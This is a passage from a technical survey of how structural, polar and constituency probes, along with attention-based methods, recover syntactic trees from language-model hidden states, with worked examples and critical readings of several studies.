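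They found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones and left the reason open. Part of it is geometric. In the example, "dog" is one link away from "The", "cats" and "barks", and those three words are two links away from each other. With ordinary distances, two points that are each 1 away from "dog" and 2 away from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, and three points can't all be opposite one another. No choice of vectors can therefore reproduce this tree. Squared distances can, if every link gets its own dimension and each word gets a 1 for every link between it and the root:

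| Word | dog–barks | The–dog | cats–dog | near–cats | the–cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| barks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cats | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The squared distance between two rows is the number of columns in which they differ, and this always equals the tree distance. For example, "near" and "barks" differ in three columns.

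The trained probe predicts a distance for every pair of words in a new sentence. Because these predictions are never exact, a further step converts them into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The university lecture *Probing for Structural Representations in Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) explains one way to find this tree, Prim's algorithm, which starts with any word and repeatedly adds the remaining word closest to the tree so far. The undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of the correct links that appear in the resulting tree.

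The simplest baseline links each word to the next one. In the example, this gives The–dog, dog–near, near–the, the–cats and cats–barks. Only The–dog and the–cats are correct, so UUAS is two out of five, or 40%, and the baseline links the verb "barks" to "cats" instead of to its subject, "dog".

A probe can score much higher and still make the same mistake. Suppose it predicts every distance correctly except that it puts "barks" 1.3 from "dog" and 1.2 from "cats". Prim's algorithm then correctly finds The–dog, dog–cats, near–cats and the–cats, but attaches "barks" to "cats" instead of to its subject, "dog". UUAS is 80% because four of the five edges are correct.

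### Results for ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probe on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. They also trained a second matrix B so that ‖Bhᵢ‖² matches a word's depth, which is the number of links between it and the root. The word with the smallest predicted depth is then the predicted root. Both results are in per cent:

| Input to the probe | UUAS | Root found |
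|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, no probe | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's static word vectors | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Averages of nearby word vectors | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| ELMo's word vectors with an untrained layer on top | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, lower contextual layer | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

The static vectors do worse than linking neighbouring words because they contain no information about position. They still identify the root in more than half the sentences, presumably because the root is usually a verb and the vectors show which words are verbs. The untrained layer is the best baseline. Hewitt and Manning found that its trees were mostly chains of neighbouring words with a few simple changes. Training ELMo raises the score by 17.2 points over this baseline, so the probe can't be learning to parse from just any contextual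 input.

Hewitt and Manning also tested how many dimensions the tree takes up. They limited the number of dimensions that B could produce, and found that accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128, although BERT-large's hidden states have 1,024. They acknowledge that a large neural network in place of B would almost certainly find more links. They chose a small probe to test the strict hypothesis that a single linear transformation makes the distances between all pairs of words match the tree. A small probe also tends to have higher selectivity than a large one.

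The scores also depend on the annotation scheme. Hewitt and Manning used Stanford Dependencies, which places a preposition between two nouns in the tree, so "near" is attached to "dog" and "cats" is attached to "near". Under this scheme, linking neighbouring words in the example sentence recovers three links instead of two. UUAS values from different schemes are therefore not comparable.

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) later trained the probe on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They first subtracted each word's static vector from its hidden states to reduce the influence of the word's meaning. UUAS typically peaked in the middle layers, and for most models the best layer was in the first half of the network. But models with a higher UUAS were not reliably better at preferring grammatical sentences.

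Agarwal and colleagues also used two variants of the probe. The orthogonal probe, which Limisiewicz and Mareček introduced in 2021, replaces B with a rotation followed by a separate scaling of each coordinate. It can express everything that B can, because any matrix amounts to a rotation, a scaling and another rotation, and the last rotation doesn't change distances. Its advantage is that the scaling factors show which directions matter for syntax. The head-word probe also computes distances after a linear transformation, but it is trained to use them to identify each word's head among the other words, with "no head" as an extra option for the root. Because the probe identifies a head for each word, the links have a direction.

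The method isn't specific to syntax, since B can be trained on any set of distances. Zhou describes a 2026 study by Orhan and colleagues that applied it to speech sounds, using distances based on how people articulate them, and to word meanings, using distances in a hierarchy of concepts. In a speech model, the structure of sounds emerged first during training, then word meaning and then syntax. But on word meaning, control models trained on French, music and environmental noise scored about as well as speech models trained on English. Some of the structure the probe finds may therefore come from simple properties of the input.

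### Adding direction and type

Dependency distances don't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". In both trees, each noun is one link from the verb and two links from the other noun. The depth probe adds the direction of the links, since the deeper of two linked words is the dependent one, but "cat" and "mouse" also have the same depth in both sentences. The sentences differ in which noun has the "subject" link to the verb and which has the "object" link. Some types of clause also have identical dependency distances.

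Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that the type is in the angle. Their polar probe works like the structural probe but also looks at the direction in which the difference between two linked words points. It trains B so that all subject links point the same way, all object links point another way, and links of different types are perpendicular. The extra term in the training loss, for two links with projected difference vectors v and v′, is

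(cos(v, v′) − same)²

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. "Same" is 1 for two links of the same type and 0 otherwise. The full loss is the structural probe's loss plus ten times the average of this term.

To identify a new link, the probe compares its vector with a typical vector for each type, which it gets by adding up the vectors of all training links of that type. Suppose the typical vectors, always head minus dependent, are (1, 0) for subjects and (0, 1) for objects, and that the probe has linked "chases" and "cat":

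| Vector | Value | Cosine with "subject" | Cosine with "object" |
|---|---|---|---|
| chases − cat | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| cat − chases | (−0.9, −0.2) | −0.98 | −0.22 |

The type is the one with the largest absolute cosine, so both rows give "subject". The sign of that cosine gives the direction. It is positive in the first row, so "chases", the first word of the subtraction, is the head. In "The mouse chases the cat", the same verb and noun would give a vector close to (0, 1), so "cat" would be labelled the object.

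For all dependency types to be perpendicular, the space needs at least one dimension per type, or 37 for Universal Dependencies. In Llama-2-7B, the polar probe worked best with 128 dimensions, far fewer than the model's 4,096.

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT-large, using English web text. They measured the labeled attachment score, which counts a link only if its existence, direction and type are all correct. The score was highest at layer 16 in all three models, reaching 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama-2-7B and 60.6% for Mistral-7B. Across the layers of Llama-2-7B, the polar probe's score was about 90% higher than the structural probe's. That comparison favors the polar probe, because the structural probe isn't trained to separate types or directions. The UUAS comparison is more informative. The two probes scored the same, so the polar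 probe added direction and type without becoming less accurate at finding which words are linked.

A further test used only the angles. It measured how well the cosine between two links distinguishes pairs of the same type from pairs of different types, where 50% is chance:

| Angles measured in | Score |
|---|---|
| Polar probe's space | 95% |
| Hidden states without a probe | 80% |
| Structural probe's space | 74% |
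| Polar probe's space, randomly initialised model | 50% |

The raw hidden states already do well. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest this is because words with the same part of speech have similar vectors. For example, a determiner link always runs between a noun and a word such as "the", so the difference between the two vectors is similar each time. The polar probe can also use this similarity, so part of its 95% may reflect which kinds of words a link joins. The structural probe does worse than the raw states because its B is not trained to keep this information.

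*Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (2022) had already recovered full trees from multilingual BERT with a linear probe. That probe has about 127,000 trainable parameters, compared with 183 million for the full parser used as an upper bound. According to Diego-Simón and colleagues, the polar probe matches the linear probe's performance with a simpler design.

Zhou distinguishes the claim that language models themselves use polar coordinates from the weaker claim that some linear subspace exists in which distances and angles describe syntax conveniently. The experiments support only the weaker claim, because another matrix could present the same information in another form.

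### Long links, deep clauses and intervening nouns

An average over ordinary text includes many easy links, such as the one between "the" and the noun after it. The harder cases are those where words close together in the tree are far apart in the sentence, or the reverse. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, the blog post that accompanied the original paper, looked at a few of them. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "was" is one link from "chef" but four from "store", even though "the store was out of food" appears word for word. In four other sentences, with more and more plural nouns between subject and verb, the probe on BERT-large kept the subject and its verb close together. The trees contained errors elsewhere, and the post left a full study to later work.

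Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, carried out such a study with the structural and polar probes. They again used layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, and trained the probes on 11,827 sentences of English web text. For each correct link, they checked whether it appeared in the minimum spanning tree. They tested the probes on ordinary text and on 80,000 sentences generated from templates, with one to three levels of nesting:

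| Structure | Example with two levels of nesting or two adverbs |
|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves |
| Clauses in the middle | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves |
| Clauses at the end | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves |
| Adverbs only | The mouse quickly and silently moves |

Adverbs and prepositional phrases both increase the distance between subject and verb, but only prepositional phrases put another noun between them. The adverbs therefore separate the effect of distance from the effect of an intervening noun, which usually occur together.

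#### Word distance and depth

On ordinary text, the probes found fewer links the further apart the two words were and the deeper the link was in the tree. When the head was ten links below the root, the probes did no better than a tree built directly from distances between the raw hidden states. In the adverb sentences, a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's. Diego-Simón and colleagues suspect that the polar probe relies less on word order because it also has to learn the direction and type of links.

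To isolate the effect of depth, they looked at the innermost clause of sentences with clauses nested in the middle, such as "the fox protects" in the example above. The subject and verb of this clause are always adjacent, but accuracy on the link between them still fell as they added more clauses around it. Here too the raw hidden states did as well as the probes, probably because adjacent words tend to have similar states.

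Within a single sentence of this type, however, the inner links were easier to recover than the outer ones. They are deeper but connect words that are closer together, so word distance seems to matter more than depth. When the clauses came at the end, every subject stood next to its verb, and accuracy was highest in the first and last clauses and lower in between.

#### Intervening nouns

A single prepositional phrase often produced a wrong tree. The polar probe tended to link the verb to both nouns and often missed the link between the preposition and its noun. For "The dog near the cats barks", a tree with this mistake might link "barks" to both "dog" and "cats", and "near" to "dog". Three of its five links would be right, for a UUAS of 60%. BERT-large, which uses context from both directions, made this error somewhat less often than the two left-to-right models.

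The probe made more mistakes when the second noun had the same number as the subject. Sentences like "The dog near the cat barks" were therefore harder than ones like "The dog near the cats barks", where "cats" doesn't agree with "barks". The effect is reversed when language models predict the next word, since a plural noun between a singular subject and its verb makes a wrong plural verb more likely. But the probe's input includes the verb, whose ending can help rule out a noun that doesn't match. The probe's error rate also rose when the verb had the wrong form, as in "The dog near the cats bark". Both results suggest that the probe finds some subjects by using number agreement as a clue rather than the tree structure itself.

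#### Unexpected words

The study also tested whether the probes' accuracy depends on how predictable a sentence is. It measured predictability with surprisal, which is −log p, where p is the probability a language model gives a word given the preceding words, so less likely words have higher surprisal. On ordinary text, surprisal made little or no difference to accuracy. In sentences with one prepositional phrase, accuracy rose slightly with the surprisal of the head and fell slightly with that of the dependent word.

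Surprisal, word distance and depth can be correlated, so Diego-Simón and colleagues trained a separate classifier that used all three to predict whether the polar probe would find a link. Distance and depth again mattered most, and surprisal had a weaker and less consistent effect.

#### What the errors say about the models

Despite these errors, both probes found links far more accurately overall than either the raw hidden states or a baseline that uses only the number of words between two words. Word order therefore can't explain all of their success. The cause of the failures is less clear. Most links in the training text join neighbouring words, so B may have learned to favour them even if the hidden states encode long links well. Diego-Simón and colleagues also mention that the models may encode trees in a way that no linear probe can read, or may fail to encode some of them correctly.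 They recommend training on sentences with many long and deep links, which would help show whether the errors come from bias in the probe or from something the model fails to encode.

The decline with word distance also fits Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis, since a probe that relied on neighbouring words would fail on the same long dependencies.

### Nonsense words

Another possible shortcut is meaning. A probe could link "dog" and "barks" because dogs bark. To remove this clue, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, took test sentences from English web text and replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words of the same grammatical form. For example, "The dog near the cats barks" could become "The blick near the drells shrims". Words like "the" and "near" stayed in place, as did endings such as the plural "-s",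 so the correct tree did not change. The test is named after Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", which the altered sentences resemble.

They trained two probes, the structural probe and the perceptron probe, on normal sentences and tested them on both versions, using the large BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 models. The perceptron probe learns the same kind of matrix as the structural probe, but adjusts it until the spanning tree is correct instead of fitting the distances.

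With the perceptron probe, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points on the nonsense sentences. All three models still beat the baselines, and BERT was 20.4 points ahead of static word vectors combined with position. For the structural probe, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell measured the correlation between predicted and correct distances, and compared it with the correlation for a tree that depends only on sentence length. BERT's lead over this tree shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 (53%), and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017 (77%). GPT-2's correlation was 0.580, just below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

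Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning and that the probes' scores should not be cited as evidence about syntax. They don't conclude that the models lack syntax. A probe trained on normal sentences may have learned to use meaning simply because it was available. A fairer test would also train the probe on nonsense sentences, but they didn't have enough invented words to do this. The invented words could also cause problems, since a model has never seen them and may have to split them into unfamiliar pieces.

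BERT's remaining lead of 20.4 points shows that the perceptron probe uses more than meaning. But the lead doesn't isolate syntax, because much of a tree can be guessed from the remaining words and endings. There are also fewer ways to get a tree wrong when its links have no direction or type. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind, compared with more than a billion when each link has a direction and one of 36 types.

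Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that probes should work better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deep links. These results need not conflict with that suggestion or with the 2025 finding that surprisal matters little, because the two experiments changed different things. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is in its place, and a known word keeps its learned vector even where it is unexpected. The word combinations in Noam Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" are absurd, but a model still has plenty of evidence that "ideas" is a noun and "sleep" a verb. It has no such evidence for invented words such as "blick" and "shrims", so it must infer their roles from endings and context.

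A probe's accuracy can therefore be unrelated to surprisal and still depend on what the model has learned about each word. If so, the probe should do much better on nonsense made of real words, like Chomsky's, than on nonsense made of invented words, like Carroll's. The comparison is indirect, though, because the two studies used different measures and shared only one model, BERT-large.

### Reading trees from attention

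All these probes need a trained matrix because hidden states don't come with a number for each pair of words. Attention weights are such numbers, so an attention head that consistently connects verbs with their subjects would reveal part of the tree directly.

*More Room for Language* (2024) describes one of the simple earlier methods for deriving trees from attention. For each attention head, the method multiplies the attention weights in the two directions between each pair of words, finds the tree with the largest total, and computes its UUAS. It then reports the best head. Multiplying the two weights discards the direction of the link. The method also can't work as it stands in left-to-right models, because an earlier word gives no weight to a later one, so every product is zero.

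Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, compare attention with dependency trees in two current left-to-right models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, and two older models. They include paths of two or three links, such as from "dog" through "cats" to "near", because an attention head might connect the ends directly.

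Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Parameter-Free Bayesian Framework for Probing Labeled Dependency Trees*, recover trees with link types from attention scores without training a probe. The accompanying code, published by ChristLBUPT as *IPBP*, first collects the scores for many annotated sentences. It then estimates how the scores of each head are distributed for each type of link, and how much information they give about the type. Finally, it uses these distributions to work out how probable each type is for a new pair of words, and builds the tree from the probabilities. The calculation rests on Bayes' rule:

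P(type | score) = f(score | type) × P(type) / f(score)

Here f is the estimated density, which is high for scores that occur often. To take a simplified case, suppose that 5% of word pairs are subject and verb, and that the score between "dog" and "barks" in some head is ten times as common among such pairs as among all others. The probability of a subject link then rises from 5% to

(10 × 0.05) / (10 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95) = 0.34

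Evidence from other heads can raise or lower it further.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on several open language models and report that it was effective compared with many competing methods. The code includes four of those methods, two of which train neural networks. The new method makes it easy to see which heads contributed to a predicted link, and it has no classifier that could memorise the task.

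The method still learns from annotated trees, which can introduce surface statistics. For example, a head that always attends to the previous word would give a high score to "The" and "dog". Because English determiners usually come right before their nouns, the method would treat that score as evidence for a determiner link, even though the head responds only to position.

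## Telling phrases and clauses apart

A dependency tree groups each word with all the words below it, which leaves out many of the phrases in a sentence. In "The dog near the cats barks", the group for "cats" is "near the cats", but no word's group is exactly "The dog" or "the cats". In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) compared dependency trees with constituency trees across the Penn Treebank. 97% of the groups in the dependency trees were also constituents, but only 54% of the constituents appeared in the dependency trees. Even a perfect dependency probe therefore wouldn't show whether hidden states encode the other phrases.

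### The phrase that joins two words

Arps and colleagues trained a probe to predict the label of the smallest phrase that contains two given words. In "the dog near the cats barks", for example, the label is "prepositional phrase" for "near" and "cats", "noun phrase" for "dog" and "cats", and "sentence" for "cats" and "barks". The probe concatenates the two words' hidden states and applies a linear classifier with 28 possible labels. Arps and colleagues tested RoBERTa, BERT and two related models, all from 2018 or 2019. With RoBERTa the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for an untrained BERT and 24.5% on a control task with arbitrary labels.

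Part of that accuracy doesn't require a phrase tree, since a probe given only the left-hand word of each pair still got 66.5%. Distance between the words also helps, because most pairs in a long sentence meet only near the top of the tree, where the label is usually some kind of sentence. All the models did better on distant pairs, and the probe identified these pairs partly from position information in the lowest layer.

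To rebuild a whole tree, Arps and colleagues used only neighbouring words, so distance can't give the answer away. One classifier predicts the label of the phrase that joins each pair of neighbours. Another predicts how many levels higher or lower that phrase is than the previous one. These are the correct answers for the example, counting the whole sentence as level 1:

| Neighbours | Smallest phrase with both | Level | Change |
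|---|---|---|---|
| The, dog | noun phrase | 3 | (start) |
| dog, near | noun phrase | 2 | −1 |
| near, the | prepositional phrase | 3 | +1 |
| the, cats | noun phrase | 4 | +1 |
| cats, barks | sentence | 1 | (top) |

Repeatedly cutting the sentence where the level is lowest produces the tree. The cut at level 1 separates "The dog near the cats" from "barks". Within the longer piece, the lowest level is 2, between "dog" and "near", so the next cut gives "The dog" and "near the cats". Another cut separates "near" from "the cats". A third classifier handles single-word phrases, such as the verb phrase "barks".

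The usual score for such trees is labeled F1. A predicted phrase counts as correct if its first word, last word and label all match a phrase in the annotated tree. Precision is the share of predicted phrases that are correct, recall is the share of annotated phrases that the probe found, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the probe places the cut between "dog" and "near" at level 1 too. The sentence then splits into three parts, "The dog", "near the cats" and "barks", and no predicted phrase covers the full subject. All five predicted phrases are correct, but the annotated tree has six, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.833 / 1.833, or 91%. As with UUAS, a probe can score high and still miss the subject.

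RoBERTa reached a labeled F1 of 82.6%, XLNet 80.5% and BERT 80.4%, while an untrained BERT got 51.4%. The models did not all make the same mistakes. The per-sentence scores for RoBERTa's and XLNet's trees had a correlation of only 0.52. Randomness in training the probe was not the main reason, since two probes trained on RoBERTa produced nearly the same trees (an F1 of 96.3% against each other).

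Arps and colleagues also wanted to rule out meaning as a shortcut. They replaced a third or two thirds of the words with others that occur elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech and the same types of dependency link. "Mr. Vinken is chairman of Elsevier N.V.", for example, became "Tata Helpern s chairman plus Elsevier Ohls". They trained and tested new probes on the altered text:

| Text | RoBERTa, labeled F1 | Untrained BERT |
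|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.6 | 51.4 |
| One third of words replaced | 77.8 | 46.1 |
| Two thirds replaced | 72.8 | 44.7 |

The trained model keeps most of its lead, so the probe can't depend mainly on which words make sense together. The loss of 9.8 points is smaller than the 15.4 that Hall Maudslay and Cotterell measured with invented words, as one would expect if models need to know a word to place it in a sentence. However, the two studies used different measures, and here the probe could adapt to nonsense during training. Some of the altered sentences are also ungrammatical, as the example shows, which may account for part of the loss.

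The replacements preserve parts of speech, so a probe that uses only the parts of speech of a few neighbouring words would still pass much of this test.

### Phrases with the same parts of speech

A harder comparison uses sequences whose parts of speech match but whose structure differs. "Day to day" forms a unit in "your day to day responses", but "plastic to plastic" does not in "sticking plastic to plastic", because the first "plastic" is the object of the verb and "to plastic" is a separate phrase. Scivetti and Schneider (2025), in *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, collected thousands of sentences with the first pattern and 456 with the second. Their probe was a logistic regression on BERT's hidden state for "to". They kept the nouns in the training and test sets separate, so a probe trained on "day to day" was never tested on that phrase.

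The probe's accuracy was above 90% from layer 5 on. A classifier given only the static vector of the noun got about 68%, because units like "day to day" tend to contain certain nouns, such as times and body parts. A control probe with arbitrary labels stayed near chance. The test set is imbalanced, with about 1,400 real units and only 72 look-alikes, so the 90% mostly measures how many real units the probe labels as real. In a separate test that also required identifying which of two meanings the unit had, the probe recognised close to 80% of the look-alikes.

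Scivetti and Schneider then scrambled the real units without retraining the probe. "Go room to room" became "Go to room room", "Go room room to", "Go to room" or "Go room to". None of these contains the unit, so the probe should reject them all. On layers 1 to 3 it often accepted them, which suggests that it was relying on the words themselves. On later layers it rejected most of them, and it did best on layer 9 for all four versions. It classified the versions that end in "to" correctly from about layer 4, and the others from layer 7 or 8.

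Success on an order the probe never saw in training is better evidence than accuracy on more text of the same kind. But the authors point out that the probe may partly respond to ungrammaticality. "Go room room to" is odd in many ways, and a probe could reject it without representing what kind of phrase "room to room" is. Scrambled versions of the look-alikes would have helped separate the two explanations.

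### Clauses with equal dependency distances

Some researchers have used a weakness of the structural probe to study clauses. The probe is trained to predict the distance between words in a dependency tree. If two types of sentence have the same dependency distances but the probe consistently predicts different ones, the difference must come from something in the hidden states other than the target, though not necessarily syntax.

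Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to pairs such as "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him". The dependency trees are identical. Many linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky nevertheless give the clause after "wanted" an extra layer of structure, which should put "they" further from the words inside the clause. Kennedy tested 33,120 such sentences on eight models, from BERT to a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and kept only the word pairs that the probe had parsed correctly. These are the average distances:

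| Pair | In the tree | With verbs like "seemed" | With verbs like "wanted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| they, annoy | 2 | 1.82 | 2.04 |
| they, to | 3 | 2.74 | 2.86 |
| they, him | 3 | 2.76 | 2.98 |
| annoy, him (comparison) | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The three distances into the clause are longer after "wanted", but the distance within it is not. For "they" and "to", the difference was statistically significant in only two of the eight models, although the extra layer lies above "to" and should affect this distance as much as the other two. Meaning could also explain the longer distances. With "wanted", "they" refers to those who want as well as those who annoy, whereas "seemed" gives "they" no role of its own. Kennedy accepts that this could produce the effect and argues that syntax and meaning are hard to separate here.

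#### Bare, infinitival and finite clauses

A companion study uses questions with three types of embedded clause:

| Clause | Example | Form of the last verb |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | What did she see him eat? | plain, without "to" |
| Infinitival | What did she expect him to eat? | plain, with "to" |
| Finite | What did she think he ate? | past tense |

In all three, "what" is the object of the last verb, so it is one link away from it. In Chomsky's framework the clauses grow from top to bottom, so more structure separates "what" from the verb. Kennedy, in *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations*, measured this distance with Hewitt and Manning's original probe for BERT-large. The analysis covers only the 4,034 of 18,252 sentences in which the probe linked "what" to the right verb.

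Finite clauses gave longer distances than bare ones. This alone might show only that BERT registers whether a verb has tense, as an appendix to the study acknowledges. The important comparison is therefore between infinitival and bare clauses, since neither has tense. Kennedy reports longer distances for infinitival clauses, but the fitted coefficients give a less tidy result. With n words between "what" and the verb, the estimated difference is

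−0.169 + 0.024n

The infinitival distance is shorter than the bare one up to n = 7 and longer after that. It is about 0.05 shorter with five words in between and about 0.07 longer with ten. There is only weak evidence that BERT distinguishes three sizes of clause, rather than just clauses with and without tense.

#### Phases

In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) tested 13 newer models on the same three types of question. The models have 1 to 27 billion parameters and come from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Chen and Chin interpret the results through phases, a concept from Chomsky's Minimalist Program, in which the grammar builds a sentence in stages from the bottom up. A phase is a part of the sentence that, once complete, is closed to further operations except at its outer edge. In English, a full clause is a phase,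 and so is the part of it made up of the verb, its object and its agent. When a word such as "what" moves from its position as the object of "eat" to the front of the question, it must leave each phase through its edge. On Chen and Chin's analysis, it crosses one phase boundary in the bare question, two in the infinitival one and three in the finite one.

They trained structural probes on ordinary English web text and applied them to 1,000 sets of three questions. The table shows how distances changed relative to the bare question, where they were about 2 to 3. The ranges cover the models' typical values at layers with a significant effect:

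| Pair | Infinitival | Finite |
|---|---|---|
| "what" and "him" or "he" | longer in 10 of 13 models | longer by 0.10 to 0.50 |
| "him" or "he" and the last verb | longer by 0.08 to 0.31 | shorter by 0.10 to 0.29 |

The main finding, in the bottom row, is that all 13 models show both effects, each at a majority of layers. The longer infinitival distance is easy to explain, since "to" stands between "him" and "eat". The shorter finite distance is harder to explain, because the two words are adjacent in both "him eat" and "he ate". If distances generally grew with the complexity of the clause, the finite distance would be longer.

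Phase theory makes no predictions about distances between hidden states, so Chen and Chin assume that words inside the same completed phase have more similar hidden states. In the finite clause, this assumption has two opposing effects, because a phase boundary separates "he" from "ate" but a larger phase contains both. The assumption doesn't determine which effect is greater, so a longer distance would also have been consistent with it.

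Other explanations are possible. "He" can only be a subject and "ate" has tense, while "him" is normally an object. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes use number agreement as a clue to a verb's subject, and they could use case and tense in the same way. The main verbs also differ in meaning. To control for that, Chen and Chin compared "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?". The infinitival distance was again longer in all 13 models, by 0.19 to 0.39, but the word "to" could explain that. The more surprising effect, that the finite distance is shorter than the bare one, did not hold in four models, where the finite distance was slightly longer.

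The claim that the dependency distances are equal also has a problem. Chen and Chin count "him" as the subject of "eat", one link away, and an automatic parser gave a constant distance in 98.8% of the sets. But in Kennedy's trees for these questions, "him" is the object of "see" or "expect", which puts it two links from "eat", while "he" is one link from "ate". If the annotators of the training text made the same choice, a probe that merely reproduced dependency distances would give the shorter finite distance. Chen and Chin mention this analysis but reply that only a constant distance matters, and under this analysis the distance isn't constant. But the analysis can't explain the top row of the table, because it would put "what" closer to the subject in the finite question, and the probes put it further away.

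#### Replacing the main verb's hidden state

Chen and Chin's best evidence comes from patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another sentence. For example, they replaced the state of "expect" in "What did she expect him to eat?" with the state of "think" from a finite question, starting in the early layers. This doesn't change the words whose distance the probe measures, their case, their tense or the "to" between them. If the model treats the patched clause as finite, "what" and "him" should move apart, and "him" and "eat" should move closer together. The opposite swap should reverse both changes.

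All four changes were in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models, typically by 0.2 to 0.6. Exchanging a verb for another of the same type changed distances by at most 0.17, with no consistent direction. In two of the other five models, the distance between "what" and the subject changed in the wrong direction in both swaps. In the remaining three, the distance between subject and verb changed in the wrong direction in one swap. Chen and Chin have no explanation for these exceptions. The reported sizes are also somewhat inflated, because Chen and Chin give the largest significant change among three neighbouring layers for each model.

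In the early layers a verb's hidden state still mostly identifies the verb, so the patch resembles swapping the word. The experiment shows that the type of main verb affects how a model represents the words after it, and in most of these models no simple measure of length or complexity predicts the effect. This is fairly good evidence that the hidden states distinguish types of clause, but weaker evidence for phases, since verbs like "think" and "expect" also differ in meaning and in whether "him" can be their object.

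### Word order in Greek clauses

Greek words can change order within a clause and keep their grammatical roles, because case endings mark those roles. For example, the Greek for "The teacher that the student likes is leaving" can also follow the word order of "The teacher that likes the student is leaving" without changing who likes whom. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) used 128 such sentences to test an 8-billion-parameter Llama model adapted to Greek. A probe could tell the subject-first order, which the paper calls canonical, from the other order best in the middle layers and hardly at all in the last ones.

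They then trained one probe on layers 20 to 31 and tested it on the earlier layers. It labelled 99.3% of the non-canonical sentences as canonical. They conclude that the late layers recode sentences towards the canonical order, based on this result and on a reversal in the sign of the probe's weights around layer 22.

The 99.3% doesn't support this, because the same probe labelled 98.0% of the canonical sentences as canonical. It gave nearly every sentence the same label, and its accuracy was 49.3%. A difference in scale between layers could cause this. Suppose a late-layer probe learns to call a sentence non-canonical if the variance of its hidden states is above 10. If the variance in the early layers is always below 1, the probe will call every sentence there canonical, whatever its word order. Rescaling each layer separately would prevent this, but the paper doesn't specify whether the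 normalisation worked that way.

The probe's input is also a problem. For each layer, Zacharopoulos and colleagues reduced all the hidden states after the start of the clause to their mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). These four numbers describe the overall distribution of the values but discard nearly all information about a hidden state's direction. For example, (1, 4, 2) and (4, 2, 1) give the same four numbers. A probe with this input can't locate a subject or a verb, or connect the two.

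The analysis can detect that word order affects the distribution of values. In a model that reads from left to right, this effect is likely even without any syntax, because reordering changes which words come before each word. The result for the middle layers therefore shows sensitivity to word order, but not that the model represents the clause's structure. The sign reversal does suggest that the relation between word order and these statistics changes in the late layers. The paper acknowledges that this might be related to how common an order is, since the canonical order is also the frequent one. The pattern held with 1,024 sentences and in two other models, but both also descend from Llama 3.1. A probe on the full hidden states, trained on one type of clause and tested on another, would be a better test of the claim about syntax.

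### Artificial grammars

In English, words, meanings and parts of speech all give hints about phrases, and linguists disagree about some of the trees. An artificial language avoids both problems. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small language models on strings of the digits 1, 2 and 3 generated by context-free grammars. Such a grammar is a set of rules for replacing a symbol with a sequence of other symbols. It starts with a single symbol for the whole string and ends with digits, so the generating program knows the true tree. One of the grammars includes these rules:

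- 8 → 1 2
- 9 → 1 1
- 9 → 1 2 1

The digits 1 2 1 1 could be an 8 followed by a 9, or a 9 followed by the beginning of another phrase. The correct reading depends on later digits and on which symbols can stand together at the next level up. The symbols at that level are ambiguous in the same way, and this continues through six levels of rules. Strings can be up to 729 digits long.

The standard way to parse these strings is dynamic programming. The method first lists the symbols that could have produced each short stretch of the string. It then joins neighbouring stretches into longer ones wherever a rule allows, reusing stored results instead of recomputing them. A lookup table of local patterns would fail because the same few digits belong to different phrases in different strings.

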